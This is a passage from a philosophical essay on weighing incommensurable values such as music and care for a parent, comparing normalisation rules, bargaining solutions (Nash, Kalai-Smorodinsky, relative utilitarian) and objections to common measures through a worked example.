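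The second argument borrows the idea of voting power, which is the chance that one person's vote will decide an election if all the ways others might vote are equally likely. The paper applies this idea by considering what a theory gains when a person's credence in it increases very slightly. If we count only how often the increase changes the decision, equal say requires the average difference between two options to be the same for every theory. If we also count how much better the new decision is by the theory's own standards, equal say requires every theory to have the same variance. The paper treats the second version as more natural because a theory has more at stake in some decisions than in others. That reason is sensible, but when applied to the musician's five options, the first version favours A and the second favours B, so the choice between them depends on a fairly fine judgement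 about what "say" means.

*Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a LessWrong post by someone who worked with the three authors on the problem, is less favourable about the search for a principled rule. It says that "in a certain sense, this work failed".

### When an option nobody would choose changes the result

All these rules violate independence, because an option can affect the scales even if nobody would choose it. Removing options from the musician's list shows how much this matters.

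| Options on the list | Rate with equal range | First choice | Rate with equal variance | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 10 | A | 8.80 | B |
| Without E | 10 | A | 9.50 | A |
| Without D | 9 | A and B tie | 7.82 | B |
| Without D and E | 9 | A and B tie | 9.02 | A |
| A and B only | 9 | A and B tie | 9 | A and B tie |

E's care score of 40 is the average, so removing E makes the remaining care scores more spread out. Their standard deviation rises from 35.2 to 39.4, while the standard deviation of the music scores rises only from 4.0 to 4.1. A point of care now counts for less, and A beats B, 2.67 to 2.54. A sibling could therefore change the musician's decision by mentioning weekend visits, even though everyone agreed that they were worse than moving in.

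Removing D changes the result under equal range. D has the lowest care score, so without it the care scores run from 10 to 100 instead of 0 to 100. This lowers the rate to nine, at which A and B tie.

If the musician applies the obvious remedy and removes dominated options before using a rule, equal range gives no answer, and equal variance ranks A higher by a margin that would disappear if one score changed slightly. If the choice is only between A and B, every rule of this kind produces a tie, because the gap between the two options is the only thing it can equalise. The tie would remain even if the conservatoire were far better for music and only slightly worse for care.

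With more than two theories, the same feature leads to circular choices. MacAskill and colleagues imagine a person with credences of 40, 30 and 30 per cent in three theories, which rank three options as follows:

- The first theory, with 40 per cent, ranks them *z*, *y*, *x*.
- The second, with 30 per cent, ranks them *x*, *z*, *y*.
- The third, with 30 per cent, ranks them *y*, *x*, *z*.

When only two options are available, the option each theory ranks higher gets 1 and the other gets 0, so the option with more credence behind it wins. The person chooses *y* over *x* and *z* over *y*, each with 70 per cent of the credence, but chooses *x* over *z* with 60 per cent. Finer scores have not prevented the circle that arose with the three flats.

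The authors therefore recommend a broad version of their rule, which equalises the variance over all the sets of options the person might ever face, each weighted by the probability of facing it. They take these probabilities from the person's "fundamental prior", the degrees of belief the person starts with before learning anything, so that the scale doesn't change as the person learns more. Deleting D or E from today's list would then make no difference.

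The broad rule is much harder to use. If music scores had a standard deviation of 3 across all the choices the musician might face, and care scores had one of 36, the rate would be 12 and A would win, but if the figures were 5 and 35, the rate would be 7 and B would win. The musician has no good way to find out which pair of figures is closer to the truth. MacAskill and colleagues accept that people often won't know such things, but reply that they are describing what makes a choice right, not giving a method for choosing.

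I think the broad rule has a more serious difficulty. Two musicians might face the same five options and be alike in how much they care about music and about their parents. One grew up expecting to play with great orchestras or not at all, and the other expected a modest career whatever happened. The first musician's possible scores for music are more spread out, so the broad rule gives each point of music less weight. But having imagined a wider range of careers doesn't seem like a reason to care less about this conservatoire place.

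### Equal say and equal worth

In section 4's case of a healthier parent, care varies only between 90 and 100. Suppose A scores 91 for care, B 100, C 95, D 90 and E 94, while the music scores stay the same. A version of the variance rule that looks only at these options still puts B first. Shrinking all the care differences to a tenth has no effect because the rule stretches them back. Following this rule, the musician would give up the conservatoire to raise the parent's care from 91 points to 100, though even at the lowest rate in the musician's range, ten points of music are worth 60 points of care.

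The broad version can avoid this mistake by comparing these small differences with the larger ones in other decisions. Its proponents prefer it partly for this reason, since telling a lie may matter little to a utilitarian and a great deal to a follower of Kant.

But equal influence over all of a person's decisions is still different from equal importance. MacAskill and colleagues consider the objection that some theories may have higher stakes than others, and that letting a theory lose doesn't wrong it, because theories, unlike people, can't be treated unfairly. The objection also applies to values. If care matters more than music in most of the musician's decisions, reducing care's influence to match music's would misrepresent how much care matters.

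The authors respond by separating three possible uses of a normalisation rule. We might use it to find out how theories really compare, to replace the real comparison so that a theory with tiny credence and enormous stakes doesn't control every decision, or to provide a scale where no real comparison exists. The authors disagree among themselves about whether equal say is relevant to the first use. For the third, they argue that a person who wants to choose rationally needs some principled way to put the theories on a common scale, and that a rule giving the theories equal say is the best available.

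This defence is reasonable if nothing else is available, just as it is reasonable to split a bill equally when nobody can remember who ordered what. But the musician already has the range of rates from section 3, so a default should at most choose a rate within it. As the table of six rules showed, different defaults within that range lead to different choices.

Giving the two values equal say also requires weights. In the debate on moral uncertainty, these come from a person's credences. The musician has no such standard (section 2), so treating the values equally is a substantive assumption about their importance. Normalisation at least gives such assumptions a definite meaning. Once the variances are equal, "care is twice as important as music" means that we double the rescaled care scores, which lowers the rate from 8.8 to 4.4. The musician accepts no rate that low, so they should reject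 either the rule or the claim about importance.

### Scoring options by how many they beat

Echenique and Núñez (2026) build a common scale from rankings instead in *Compromise by "Multimatum"*. They imagine the Roman consuls Caesar and Bibulus choosing a policy *x* between 0 and 1. Caesar's utility is 1 − *x* and Bibulus's is √*x*. Raising Caesar's utility from 0.8 to 1 lowers Bibulus's from about 0.4 to 0, but the two changes are on different scales, so we can't say which is larger.

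The proposal replaces each consul's utility for a policy *x* with a canonical utility, the share of all possible policies that the consul considers no better than *x*. Caesar's is 1 − *x* and Bibulus's is *x*. These shares depend only on how each consul ranks the policies, not on the numbers used to measure his satisfaction. The compromise is the policy that makes the lower of the two shares as high as possible, which is 0.5. Maximizing the lower of the two original utilities would have selected a policy of about 0.38.

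Echenique and Núñez's model has infinitely many options, but they note that designers of school-assignment systems already do something similar when they compare how many pupils get their first, second or third choice. For each of the musician's five options, we can count how many of the five, including the option itself, are no better than it.

| Option | Share for music | Share for care | Lower of the two |
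|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| E | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

C comes first, and it stays first if we delete D, E or both. It wins mainly because we took the lower of each option's two shares instead of adding them. Adding them would have left B and C tied on 1.6. Taking the lower share also hides some differences that matter, since B and E both score 0.6 although B dominates E.

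Looking at the worse-served value does protect it in a way that adding scores doesn't. When the variance rule selects B, music gets no more than it would if the musician carried on as now. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, argues against using variance normalisation to choose a compromise between agents with different goals, because it can leave some of them worse off than they would be with no compromise. He therefore prefers a bargaining solution.

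Canonical utilities still depend on which options we count. Suppose the musician hears of three more conservatoires abroad, each scoring 5 for care and between 6 and 9 for music. A dominates all of them, so the musician would never choose one. But five of the eight options are now no better than A for care, which raises A's lower share to 0.625. Only four are no better than C for music, so C's lower share falls to 0.5. The musician should therefore go abroad.

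In the infinite model, a measure of how much each set of policies counts replaces the list. Echenique and Núñez prove that almost any efficient policy is the compromise under some measure, as long as it is neither party's favourite. They describe their scale as a pragmatic proposal and don't claim to have solved the ethical problem of comparing one person's gains with another's. Two consuls might accept a measure because it treats every policy alike. The musician would have to decide whether to count three similar conservatoires as three options or one, and can't work that out from the rankings for music and care.

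## Bargaining between values without a common measure

The rescaling rules in section 7 had to put music and care on a common scale to rank the musician's options. Bargaining theory starts from what each party would have without an agreement, and looks for an agreement that is better for all of them. If we treat the musician's values as the parties, we can tell whether an agreement is better for each value from that value's scores alone.

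The standard theory comes from the mathematician John Nash. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who can cooperate in more than one way and asked how much each should expect to gain. What happens if they reach no agreement is the disagreement point. Each person has an interval scale based on preferences between gambles, and Nash sets its zero at the disagreement point but leaves the unit free. He then makes three assumptions about the agreement two rational people would reach:

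1. No other available agreement is better for both of them.
2. If we remove other possible agreements but leave this one, it remains the solution.
3. If the two people's positions are symmetrical, they gain equally.

Nash proved that the only rule satisfying all three conditions is to choose the agreement that maximizes the product of the parties' gains.

Suppose the musician's life stays as it is if the values reach no agreement. D is then the disagreement point. We can rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1.

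| Option | Gain for music | Gain for care | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a conservatoire abroad | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| B: moving in with the parent | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| C: part-time study and part-time care | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| E: the present job with weekend visits | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

C wins with or without the rescaling, which only makes the table easier to read. On the original ratings, C's product is 250 and A's is 100. If the musician rated music out of 1,000, both products would be 100 times as large, and C's would still be two and a half times A's. Moving a scale's zero has no effect either, because each gain is a difference between two scores. The rule can therefore be used without first setting an exchange rate between the values.

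Nash's example is a barter between Bill and Jack, who have no money. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units on his scale and Jack gains 5 on his, but the units are arbitrary, so this doesn't mean Bill does better. If they had money, and each valued it in proportion to the amount, Nash's rule would give them equal profits. A common currency would therefore let us say they had gained equally, but Bill and Jack can reach a deal without one.

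Unwanted options also affect this rule less than they affect the rescaling rules. The three extra conservatoires that changed the compromise at the end of section 7 have products between 30 and 45 on the original ratings, so C still wins.

But multiplying gains is still a way of trading them off. Moving from A to C halves the gain for music and multiplies the gain for care by five, so the product rises and the rule ranks C higher. Under this rule, doubling one gain exactly offsets halving the other. The musician may disagree. Starting from A, the rule favors trading one point of music for two points of care, since 9 × 12 is more than 10 × 10, but in section 3 the musician was sure that a point of music was worth at least six points of care.

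The problem is clearer with B. Because B leaves music where it is now, its product is zero however much moving in would help the parent. Each of two negotiators can refuse a deal that gives them nothing, but it is much less obvious that each of one person's values should have a veto.

### A chance of care and partial care

Nash's proof assumes that the parties can also agree on lotteries. If the musician goes abroad with probability *p* and otherwise moves in with the parent, the expected gains are *p* for music and 1 − 0.9*p* for care. Their product is largest when *p* is 5/9, where it is 0.278, compared with 0.25 for C. This lottery has the same expected care as C and slightly more expected music. A lottery can improve on C because C lies just below the straight line from A to B (see section 4).

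These numbers illustrate Nash's proof. We multiply the music gains by 9/5 and the care gains by 2, so that the lottery scores 1 on both. A now scores 1.8 and 0.2, B scores 0 and 2, and C scores 0.9 and 1, so no option's two scores add up to more than 2. These options fit inside a larger, symmetrical set of possibilities that also stays within this limit. By the first and third assumptions, the larger set's solution is the point where both scores are 1. By the second, that point remains the solution when we remove the possibilities the musician can't have.

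The multipliers also imply an exchange rate, since they make one point of music count as much as nine points of care. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proves a general version of this for two players who build a machine to act for them both. If the machine can randomise between policies, a policy is efficient only if it maximises some weighted sum of the players' expected utilities. A bargain over lotteries therefore ends with an exchange rate even though it didn't start with one. But the musician couldn't have used that rate to choose the lottery, because A, B and every lottery between them tie at that rate.

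The musician should also ask whether a chance of full care is worth as much as partial care. As in section 4, scoring part-time care at 0.5 now means that, judged by care alone, it is as good as an even chance of full care or none, which the musician may not have intended. If the parent needs help with meals every week, a coin toss between constant help and no help is a poor substitute for reliable visits.

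Suppose the musician judges part-time study to be as good for music as a 70 per cent chance of the conservatoire, with no music otherwise, and judges part-time care in the same way against full care. C then scores 0.7 on both values, and the other scores don't change. The product of C's scores is 0.49, and no lottery does better. Whether the musician should study part-time or draw lots therefore depends on what the original ratings meant.

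Lotteries raise a further difficulty for a single person. Suppose the musician draws lots and the result is B. Under Nash's rule, B has a value of 0 and another draw has a value of 0.278, so a musician who applies the rule again will draw again. Two people might agree to accept the first result because each had a fair chance of winning. The musician could also decide to accept it, but fairness to music and care is a weak reason to do so.

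### What happens without an agreement

Nash limits his theory to cases in which neither person can affect the other's well-being without consent. In his example, Bill and Jack each keep their own belongings if they don't reach a deal. The musician's two values, music and care, have no such fallback, because whatever the musician does affects both. We therefore have to decide what counts as a failure to agree, and that choice can change the result.

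| If the values don't agree | Best of the listed options | Best lottery |
|---|---|---|
| D: carrying on as now | C | 5/9 chance of A, 4/9 chance of B |
| E: the present job with weekend visits | C | 1/3 chance of A, 2/3 chance of B |
| An even lottery between A and B | None is better for both values | The same even lottery |

Starting from E instead of D cuts the chance of going abroad from 56 to 33 per cent, although neither the conservatoire nor the parent's needs have changed. The chance falls because E is a better fallback for care than D. A musician who was in the habit of visiting every weekend would therefore be less likely to go abroad.

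The even lottery leaves nothing to bargain over, because A, B and C are each worse than the lottery for either music or care. The lottery has an expected score of 5 for music and 55 for care. C also scores 5 for music but only 50 for care. A is worse than the lottery for care, and B is worse for music.

This starting point can arise naturally, as in the moral parliament, which Bostrom (2009) proposed in joint work with Toby Ord as a way to deal with moral uncertainty. Each moral theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to how probable the person thinks it is. Bostrom said the parliament was a metaphor and not literally correct. Newberry and Ord (2021) developed the idea in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* and favoured proportional chances voting, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

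If music and care had equal numbers of delegates who voted for their favourites, A and B would each have an even chance. The two sides would agree to vote for C only if both expected to gain, and on the musician's scores neither would. Both would if C scored 6 for music and 60 for care. With the original scores, the parliament therefore picks A or B with equal probability, whereas Nash's rule, without lotteries, selects part-time study. The results differ because the fallback if nobody compromises is an even chance of A or B in the parliament, but D under Nash's rule.

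Parties may also try to improve their position by threatening a worse outcome if they fail to agree. Treutlein, writing about cooperation between distant agents, describes a game in which two players each get 3 if they act independently. One of them can reduce the other's payoff to −3 by accepting 2. If they bargain from those payoffs, Nash's rule gives the threatened player a gain of 5.5, for a total of 2.5, and the other a gain of 2.75, for a total of 4.75. The threatened player therefore does worse than if both had acted independently.

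Treutlein thinks rational agents should refuse to give in to coercion, and doubts that people can always commit to carrying out coercive threats. A value can't plan a threat. The nearest equivalent might be that a musician who gave up the conservatoire would resent it and be poor company for the parent. If that is likely, B is worse for care, and the musician should lower B's care score. But it would be a mistake to treat the resentment as a bargaining position too, because the musician would then give music a larger share based on a feeling that time or a frank conversation might have changed.

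### Equal fractions and sums

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced Nash's assumptions with a different set of four and derived a different rule. Under this rule, each party gains the same fraction of the most it could gain, and that fraction is as large as possible. One of the assumptions is that if new possibilities raise the most one party could gain without changing the other's maximum, the first party should not end up with less.

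With D as the disagreement point, C gives each value half of its largest possible gain. If we allow lotteries, the rule gives a 10/19 chance of A (about 53 per cent), close to Nash's 56 per cent.

The two rules differ more when several parties want the same thing. Treutlein imagines a surplus divided among three players, two of whom have identical aims. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives half the surplus to the shared aim, while Nash's gives it two thirds. He considers the equal split an objection to Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, because two players should count for more than one.

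The same example counts against Nash's rule when the values belong to one person. Suppose we divide care into the parent's health and the parent's company, as in section 2, and both give the options the same scores as care did. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule still gives A a 53 per cent chance. Under Nash's rule, we now multiply by the gain for care twice, which lowers the chance of A from 56 to 37 per cent. The result of Nash's rule therefore depends on how we count the values, as it does with equal budgets.

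Under both rules, a lottery can rank above each of its possible results. Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, argues that this ranking is irrational. His example is an arbitrator who must give an indivisible item to one of two people. Under both rules, the arbitrator should toss a coin. In expected utility theory, however, the value of a coin toss is the average of the values of its two results, so it can't be higher than both.

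Peitler therefore adds two requirements. An option that was best before lotteries became available must still be among the best afterwards, and if two options tie for best, any available lottery between them must tie with them too. He combines these with efficiency, independence from the choice of units, a form of symmetry and a weaker version of Nash's second assumption. Under the weaker version, removing options can't change the solution as long as the most each party could gain stays the same.

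Only the relative utilitarian rule meets all these requirements. It divides each party's gains by the most that party could gain, then adds the results. With D as the disagreement point, this gives the same totals as equal range in section 7, because D has the lowest score on both values. A has the highest total, 1.1, so the musician should go abroad.

We can see why the requirements lead to A by imagining its mirror image, an option that gains 0.1 for music and 1.0 for care. In a symmetrical set of options where these two are the best, symmetry makes them tie. By Peitler's two new requirements, every lottery between them also ties, and the gains from each add up to 1.1. The musician's other options all fall below this total. We can then remove the mirror image and everything else the musician can't have. A still wins, because B remains available and keeps the maximum possible gain for care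 the same.

Peitler also asks how much it would be worth giving up to use a lottery. Suppose, in his single-item example, that using the lottery might destroy the item. Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule would both select the lottery at any risk below 100 per cent. If the musician had only A and B to choose from, Nash's rule would select a lottery between them over A even with a 39 per cent risk of ending up with D. That would be a strange risk to take, since D is worse than A for both music and care.

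According to Peitler, coin tosses seem attractive partly because people care about how a decision is made, and partly because a toss prevents a biased arbitrator from favouring someone. The first reason doesn't apply to music and care. The second may apply, since the musician could be biased towards an option that is already tempting, but if one option is better, tossing a coin to avoid that bias risks choosing the worse one.

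The relative utilitarian rule has its own problem, because it can rank a very unequal division as highly as an equal one. If two people divide a dollar and each values money in proportion to the amount, the rule ranks every complete division equally, including giving the whole dollar to one of them. Similarly, suppose the musician has ten free hours a week and each hour adds the same amount to whichever value gets it. Nash's rule gives each value five hours. The relative utilitarian rule is indifferent to how the hours are divided, and a slight increase in the weight of either value would give that value all ten.

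Some writers therefore reject the assumption that a compromise must follow expected utility theory. *Coalitional agency*, an essay on agents made up of subagents, endorses the arguments for this in Scott Garrabrant's series on "geometric rationality". Garrabrant rejects the independence axiom, which requires a preference between two gambles to stay the same when each is mixed with the same third possibility in the same proportion. Someone who obeys this axiom can't prefer a coin toss between A and B to getting whichever of the two they like more. The word "geometric" also suits Nash's rule, since the options with the largest product of gains also have the largest geometric mean of gains.

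The ten free hours aren't a good reason to give up the axiom, though. After four hours of practice, a fifth probably does less for music than the first did. If extra hours do less and less for each value, a weighted sum will often divide the time between the two values too. The musician can therefore want some of both without preferring a lottery to each of its results.

### High stakes and several decisions at once

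The fact that units don't matter can help when someone is torn between moral theories. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Cotton-Barratt and Greaves (2023) model such a person as several internal parts, each committed to a different theory, that bargain over what to do. They compare this with maximising expected choice-worthiness (section 7), which can lead to what they call fanaticism, where a theory the person finds extremely unlikely determines the decision because the stakes would be enormous if it were true.

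Bargaining seems somewhat less prone to this. If we multiply all of a theory's scores by a billion, every Nash product grows by the same factor, so the options keep the same order. Even so, Cotton-Barratt and Greaves tentatively conclude that maximising expected choice-worthiness is the better approach.

A rule that ignores exaggerated stakes will also ignore real ones, as the variance rule did in section 7's case of a healthier parent. C still has the largest Nash product in that case, but choosing it over A would lose five points of music, worth at least 30 points of care to the musician, and gain only four points of care.

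Bargaining over several decisions together can help, because each value can then give way where it has less to lose. Suppose the musician faces two conflicts this month:

| Conflict | If music wins | If care wins |
|---|---|---|
| An audition on a quiet day at home | 9 points for music | 1 point for care |
| A rehearsal during the parent's operation | 1 point for music | 9 points for care |

If the values bargain over each conflict separately, Nash's rule selects an even lottery both times, and each value's expected gain is five points. If they bargain over both at once, the musician goes to the audition and misses the rehearsal, and each value gains nine. The two scales still don't need a common unit, because the improvement depends on music having more at stake in the first conflict than in the second, and care having less.

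This is a good argument for making plans that cover more than one decision. But the musician can't list every future conflict, and the deal works only if they actually miss the rehearsal after going to the audition.

### Who decides how strong the parties are

Nash says his third assumption expresses equal bargaining skill. A weighted version of his rule drops this assumption and raises each gain to a power, its weight, before multiplying. If music has a weight of *w* and care has 1 − *w*, the best lottery gives A a probability of 10*w*/9, until it reaches certainty when *w* is 0.9. Choosing the weights therefore amounts to choosing the odds of going abroad, which are 56 per cent with equal weights and 74 per cent when music has two thirds of the weight.

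Under moral uncertainty, a person's confidence in each theory can supply the weights. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) uses that confidence to divide resources between the theories' representatives, like the proportional shares in section 2. The musician has no such confidence levels to use as weights.

Economists also explain bargaining power with a model, described by Treutlein, in which two parties take turns making offers and each refusal carries some risk that talks will break down. As that risk approaches zero, the outcome approaches Nash's solution. If the parties discount the future instead, the more impatient one is in a weaker position because it will accept less to get an agreement sooner.

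This makes sense for people haggling over a price but gives a bad answer for the musician. If the parent suddenly needed an operation, caring for the parent would become urgent, which would weaken its bargaining position just when it mattered more. A person selling a house in a hurry may have to accept a low offer, but the musician has no reason to exploit the parent's urgency.

Critch's players have a different reason to let their influence change. They hold different beliefs, and an efficient policy gradually gives more weight to whichever player predicts events better. Suppose one player puts the chance that the parent's health will hold at 80 per cent and the other puts it at 40 per cent. If they start with equal weights and the parent's health fails, their new weights are in the ratio of 20 to 60, the chances they gave to that outcome, so the second player ends up with three quarters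 of the influence. Both may welcome this deal in advance because each expects to be right.

A musician weighing a career against caring for a parent should use the same forecast of the parent's health when considering both. If their hopes for the career make them expect recovery, while their worry makes them expect decline, they should use the medical evidence to settle on one estimate. Giving more weight to care because the gloomier forecast came true would confuse how likely the parent is to need help with how much that help matters.

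### Keeping the agreement

*Coalitional agency* asks what would make agreements between subagents binding without an outside enforcer, such as the courts that enforce contracts between people. Later versions of an agent may face strong pressure to break commitments that earlier versions made, especially if those commitments were badly mistaken. The essay suggests that an agent who breaks its past self's commitments has less reason to expect its future self to keep its current ones. Agents might therefore come to value loyalty to themselves. The essay calls these ideas speculative and vague.

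The suggestion is plausible for the deal about the audition and the operation. If the musician goes to the audition and then also attends the rehearsal, they will find it harder to believe themselves the next time they say they will put care first later. Loyalty to themselves therefore gives them a reason to stay with the parent, even though the value of music has no obligation to the value of care.

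But it can't be a reason to keep every commitment. The essay describes a medieval believer whose most important goal is for their soul to reach heaven, and who then learns that there are no souls. Keeping that goal would be pointless, so the believer should drop it or find a sensible replacement, such as avoiding torture while alive. The musician may likewise have resolved at 15 to become a soloist or give up playing, before knowing what other musical lives were like.

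With three or more parties, an agreement may also fail because some of them would do better without the others. In one of Treutlein's examples, Nash's rule gives three players about 4.33, 4.33 and 5.67, but the first two could leave and guarantee themselves 5 each. Similarly, if the musician also valued seeing old friends, a city where the parent couldn't easily visit might be better for both music and friendship. Two people could leave the third, but the musician would still have a parent to care for. Even if ignoring one value would be better for the other two, that doesn't show that it should count for less.

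The parties might also misreport their scores. Multiplying all of one's scores by the same number gains nothing, since Nash's rule ignores the unit, but misreporting the size of one gain relative to another can change the result. If the musician scored part-time study at 1 for music instead of 5, C's product on the original scales would fall from 250 to 50, and A would win with 100. Nash avoids this problem by assuming that each person fully understands what the other wants.

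This can happen within one person without anyone deceiving anyone else. A musician who longs to go abroad might sincerely come to believe that part-time study is worthless.

Peitler designed a bargaining procedure that tests such claims. Each player proposes an option and gives a number between zero and one for how good it is for each player. If the proposals differ, the one whose numbers have the higher total goes to a vote. Each player can then accept the option or take a gamble. The gamble has a probability of success equal to the number claimed for that player. If it succeeds, the player can choose any option, and if it fails, the result is the disagreement point. If someone claims that an option is worth 0.9 to a player who values it at 0.5, that player will prefer the gamble and reject the option.

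The procedure relies on players who know each other's preferences and make separate choices, so the musician can't use it directly. But its gamble is a good test of a suspicious score. If part-time study is worth only 1 out of 10 for music, then the musician, considering music alone, should prefer a 20 per cent chance of the conservatoire and an 80 per cent chance of no music. If they wouldn't, the score is too low.

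A conflict may also end without negotiation. *Coalitional agency* suggests that even unsophisticated subagents might keep considerable influence because they gained it early, much as childhood goals still affect what adults do. Perhaps the musician practises whenever a concert is near, phones home whenever guilt becomes uncomfortable, and puts off every decision when both happen at once. Upbringing and habit could have produced each of these responses separately. An observer could work out an exchange rate from any one of them, but would have no reason to expect the rates to match.

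This may describe many people better than Nash's rule does, and it needs neither a common currency nor an agreement between the values. But the influence a value has built up is a poor guide to its importance. Music may influence the musician strongly because a teacher praised them when they were eight, while care may influence them less because the parent never asked for help. If the musician used these differences as bargaining weights, the parent would get less care because they hadn't asked for it.

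## Does a common measure hide the conflict it is meant to settle?

Suppose the musician settles on a rate of eight care points per point of music, whether through reflection, a rule or a bargain. The conservatoire (A) then totals 90 and the parent's house (B) totals 100, so the musician goes home. A critic could say that this calculation has settled nothing. The musician still has no orchestra, and the conflict has merely dropped out of sight. The argument has four premises:

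1. Music and care each make a claim that the other can't meet.
2. A common measure gives each option a single number.
3. The number doesn't show which claim went unmet.
4. The exchange rate behind the number already contains the verdict.

The critic concludes that the musician settled the conflict some other way, and that expressing the settlement in a common measure only makes it look calculated.

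We can grant that the musician has separate reasons to practice and to care for the parent, since keeping the parent company won't teach the musician a concerto. But the reasons are separate in easy choices too. If the parent falls during practice, the musician should go and help, even though that leaves the scales unfinished. The argument therefore depends on what a total hides and where the exchange rate comes from.

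### What a total leaves out

At a rate of eight, the totals for the three undominated options are as follows.

| Option | Points from music | Points from care | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a conservatoire abroad | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| B: moving in with the parent | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| C: part-time study and part-time care | 40 | 50 | 90 |

A and C have the same total, but the parent gets five times as much care under C. Anyone who saw only the last column would miss this. Minsky warned about this kind of concealment in *Quantity and Quality*. The obvious remedy is to keep the other two columns, which show that if the musician chooses B, music gets no points, whereas A would have given it 80.

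This answers most of the complaint about the single number, because the total hides the unmet claim only if someone discards the separate scores. But those scores are summaries too, so ten points of care might mean a weekly phone call and a visit at Christmas, or a professional carer whom the parent dislikes.

The care score also measures how much care the parent gets, not how much the musician owes them. If the musician had promised to come home, choosing A would break that promise, but the care score would still be ten. If we deducted points for the broken promise, the care column would no longer measure care. It would be clearer to note the promise beside the table.

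### Where the verdict comes from

The critic is right that the exchange rate already contains the verdict if the musician found the rate by asking whether full music was worth 90 points of care. Section 4 showed that this question restates the choice between A and B. But if the musician worked out the rate from smaller trades, they may have learned that it favoured B only when they did the sum, and the calculation would then have produced the verdict, perhaps an unwelcome one.

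A defender of common measures might add that nobody can avoid having a rate. Going abroad, for example, implies a rate of at least nine points of care per point of music. On this view, stating the rate lets other people examine a comparison the musician has to make anyway. If the musician claims a rate of eight, a sister can point out that the musician recently missed the parent's birthday, giving up 12 points of care for a masterclass worth one point of music.

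The defender is right that a stated rate is easier to criticise, but the claim about implied rates is too strong. A choice implies such a limit only if the rate is constant (section 1). A musician who picks A from a set of eligible options, as Raz allows, may have no rate in mind. "At least nine" would then be an observer's description of the choice and would not explain it.

Refusing to state a rate can also hide a conflict. Communities treat some values as sacred, exempting them from trade-offs with money. *Sacred versus Pseudo-Sacred Values* (2017) argues that people defer less to such values as the stakes rise, because nobody can fund every sacred cause without limit, and that implicit prices are therefore inevitable. A hospital that refuses on principle to put a price on a life must still decide which treatments to fund. If it never states the limits its budget implies, the patients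 it turns away can't see what it weighed against their treatment.

Individuals may do something similar when they spend money on people they love. In *The price of not putting a price on love*, McGraw, Davis and colleagues studied purchases for weddings and funerals. People chose expensive, high-quality items over cheaper ones they found equally appealing, searched less for low prices and were less willing to negotiate. The researchers conclude that people pay indirectly to avoid trading love against money. The couple or the mourners avoid thinking about how much money they are giving up, but they still have less for everything else.

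The critic has a good case against giving a total without its components, and against choosing a rate to fit the answer. A musician who shows the component scores and explains where the rate came from avoids both faults.

### Regret and what the musician still owes

A pluralist may offer regret as further evidence that a common measure leaves something out. A musician who gives up the conservatoire for an option worth ten points more may still miss the conservatoire for years. If the points measured everything that mattered, there would seem to be nothing to regret, just as nobody who swaps a €10 note for a €20 note misses the smaller one.

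According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the feeling that one option can't replace another is compatible with a clear ranking. You might prefer two scoops of vanilla ice cream to one scoop of chocolate and still feel that the vanilla can't replace the chocolate. James Griffin calls this feature irreplaceability and argues that people often mistake it for evidence of incommensurability. Regret may also be rational even when the options are comparable, according to the entry, which cites Thomas Hurka (1996).

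Even someone who recognised only one value could have this kind of regret. Suppose a violinist cares only about music, and leaves a string quartet for an opera orchestra because the orchestra offers more of it. The violinist can reasonably miss the quartet, since the orchestra offers nothing like working out a slow movement with three other players. Giving up the €10 note for a larger one leaves no regret because the larger note can do everything the smaller one could. So regret shows that the two goods differ in some way that matters to the person, but not that they lack a common unit.

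A harsher example comes from the novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which a guard at a Nazi concentration camp forces Sophie to choose which of her two children will live, and will have both killed if she refuses. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong calls such dilemmas symmetrical, because the same consideration supports both sides. A scale could show that the two deaths were equally bad, but nobody would infer that Sophie had nothing to regret.

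Regret is therefore poor evidence against a common measure. But a musician who uses one might wrongly assume that choosing the higher-scoring option cancels any obligations that supported the other. Suppose they accept a rate of ten and go abroad, because A beats B by 110 points to 100. The parent then gets 90 fewer points of care than under B. The musician may owe the parent an honest explanation, help with finding a carer and regular visits. At a rate of 14, A would win by 50 points instead of ten, but the parent would need just as much help, so the musician can't use the margin to decide what to do for the parent afterwards.

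### Goods that people refuse to price

The objection so far has been that a common measure leaves something out. Raz suggests that some comparisons do more damage, because certain relationships depend on people not making them. He imagines someone offering you a large sum of money to leave your spouse for a month, which would make most people indignant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Raz attributes this reaction partly to the symbolic significance of judging companionship to be incommensurable with money. He thinks a person must believe the two are incommensurable to be capable of having that kind of relationship.

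Raz thinks that someone who gives up companionship for money has chosen a life that may be fulfilling in many ways but can't include real companionship. He doesn't mean that companionship is worth more than any amount of money, because then taking the money would be against reason, and he denies that it is.

Chang objects that Raz's argument seems to make incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. Two people could have equally good company at home, but that company would be incommensurable with money only for the one who takes part in the convention of marriage as Raz understands it. Raz might accept this, since he is describing what certain relationships require. But then his argument wouldn't show that companionship and money are incommensurable for everyone.

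It is also unclear how many choices Raz's example rules out. A sailor leaves a spouse for months at a time to earn wages, and few people think this shows a lack of love. The employer pays for the sailor's work, and the absence is a side effect, whereas in Raz's example the money buys the absence. A couple can therefore refuse Raz's offer on principle while making other choices from which an observer could infer a rate of exchange between money and time together.

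The musician is more like the sailor, since the conservatoire isn't paying the musician to neglect the parent. The parent might still be hurt to find a table that scored their care out of 100. This gives the musician a reason to be tactful, and perhaps to stop thinking in points once they are at the bedside, but it doesn't show that the table's comparison is mistaken.

Elizabeth Anderson starts from a different account of value. On her view, something is good, roughly, if it is rational to value it, and we value different things with different attitudes. If a comparison between the overall values of two goods serves no practical purpose, there is no truth about which is better. She gives three reasons why a comparison might be useless:

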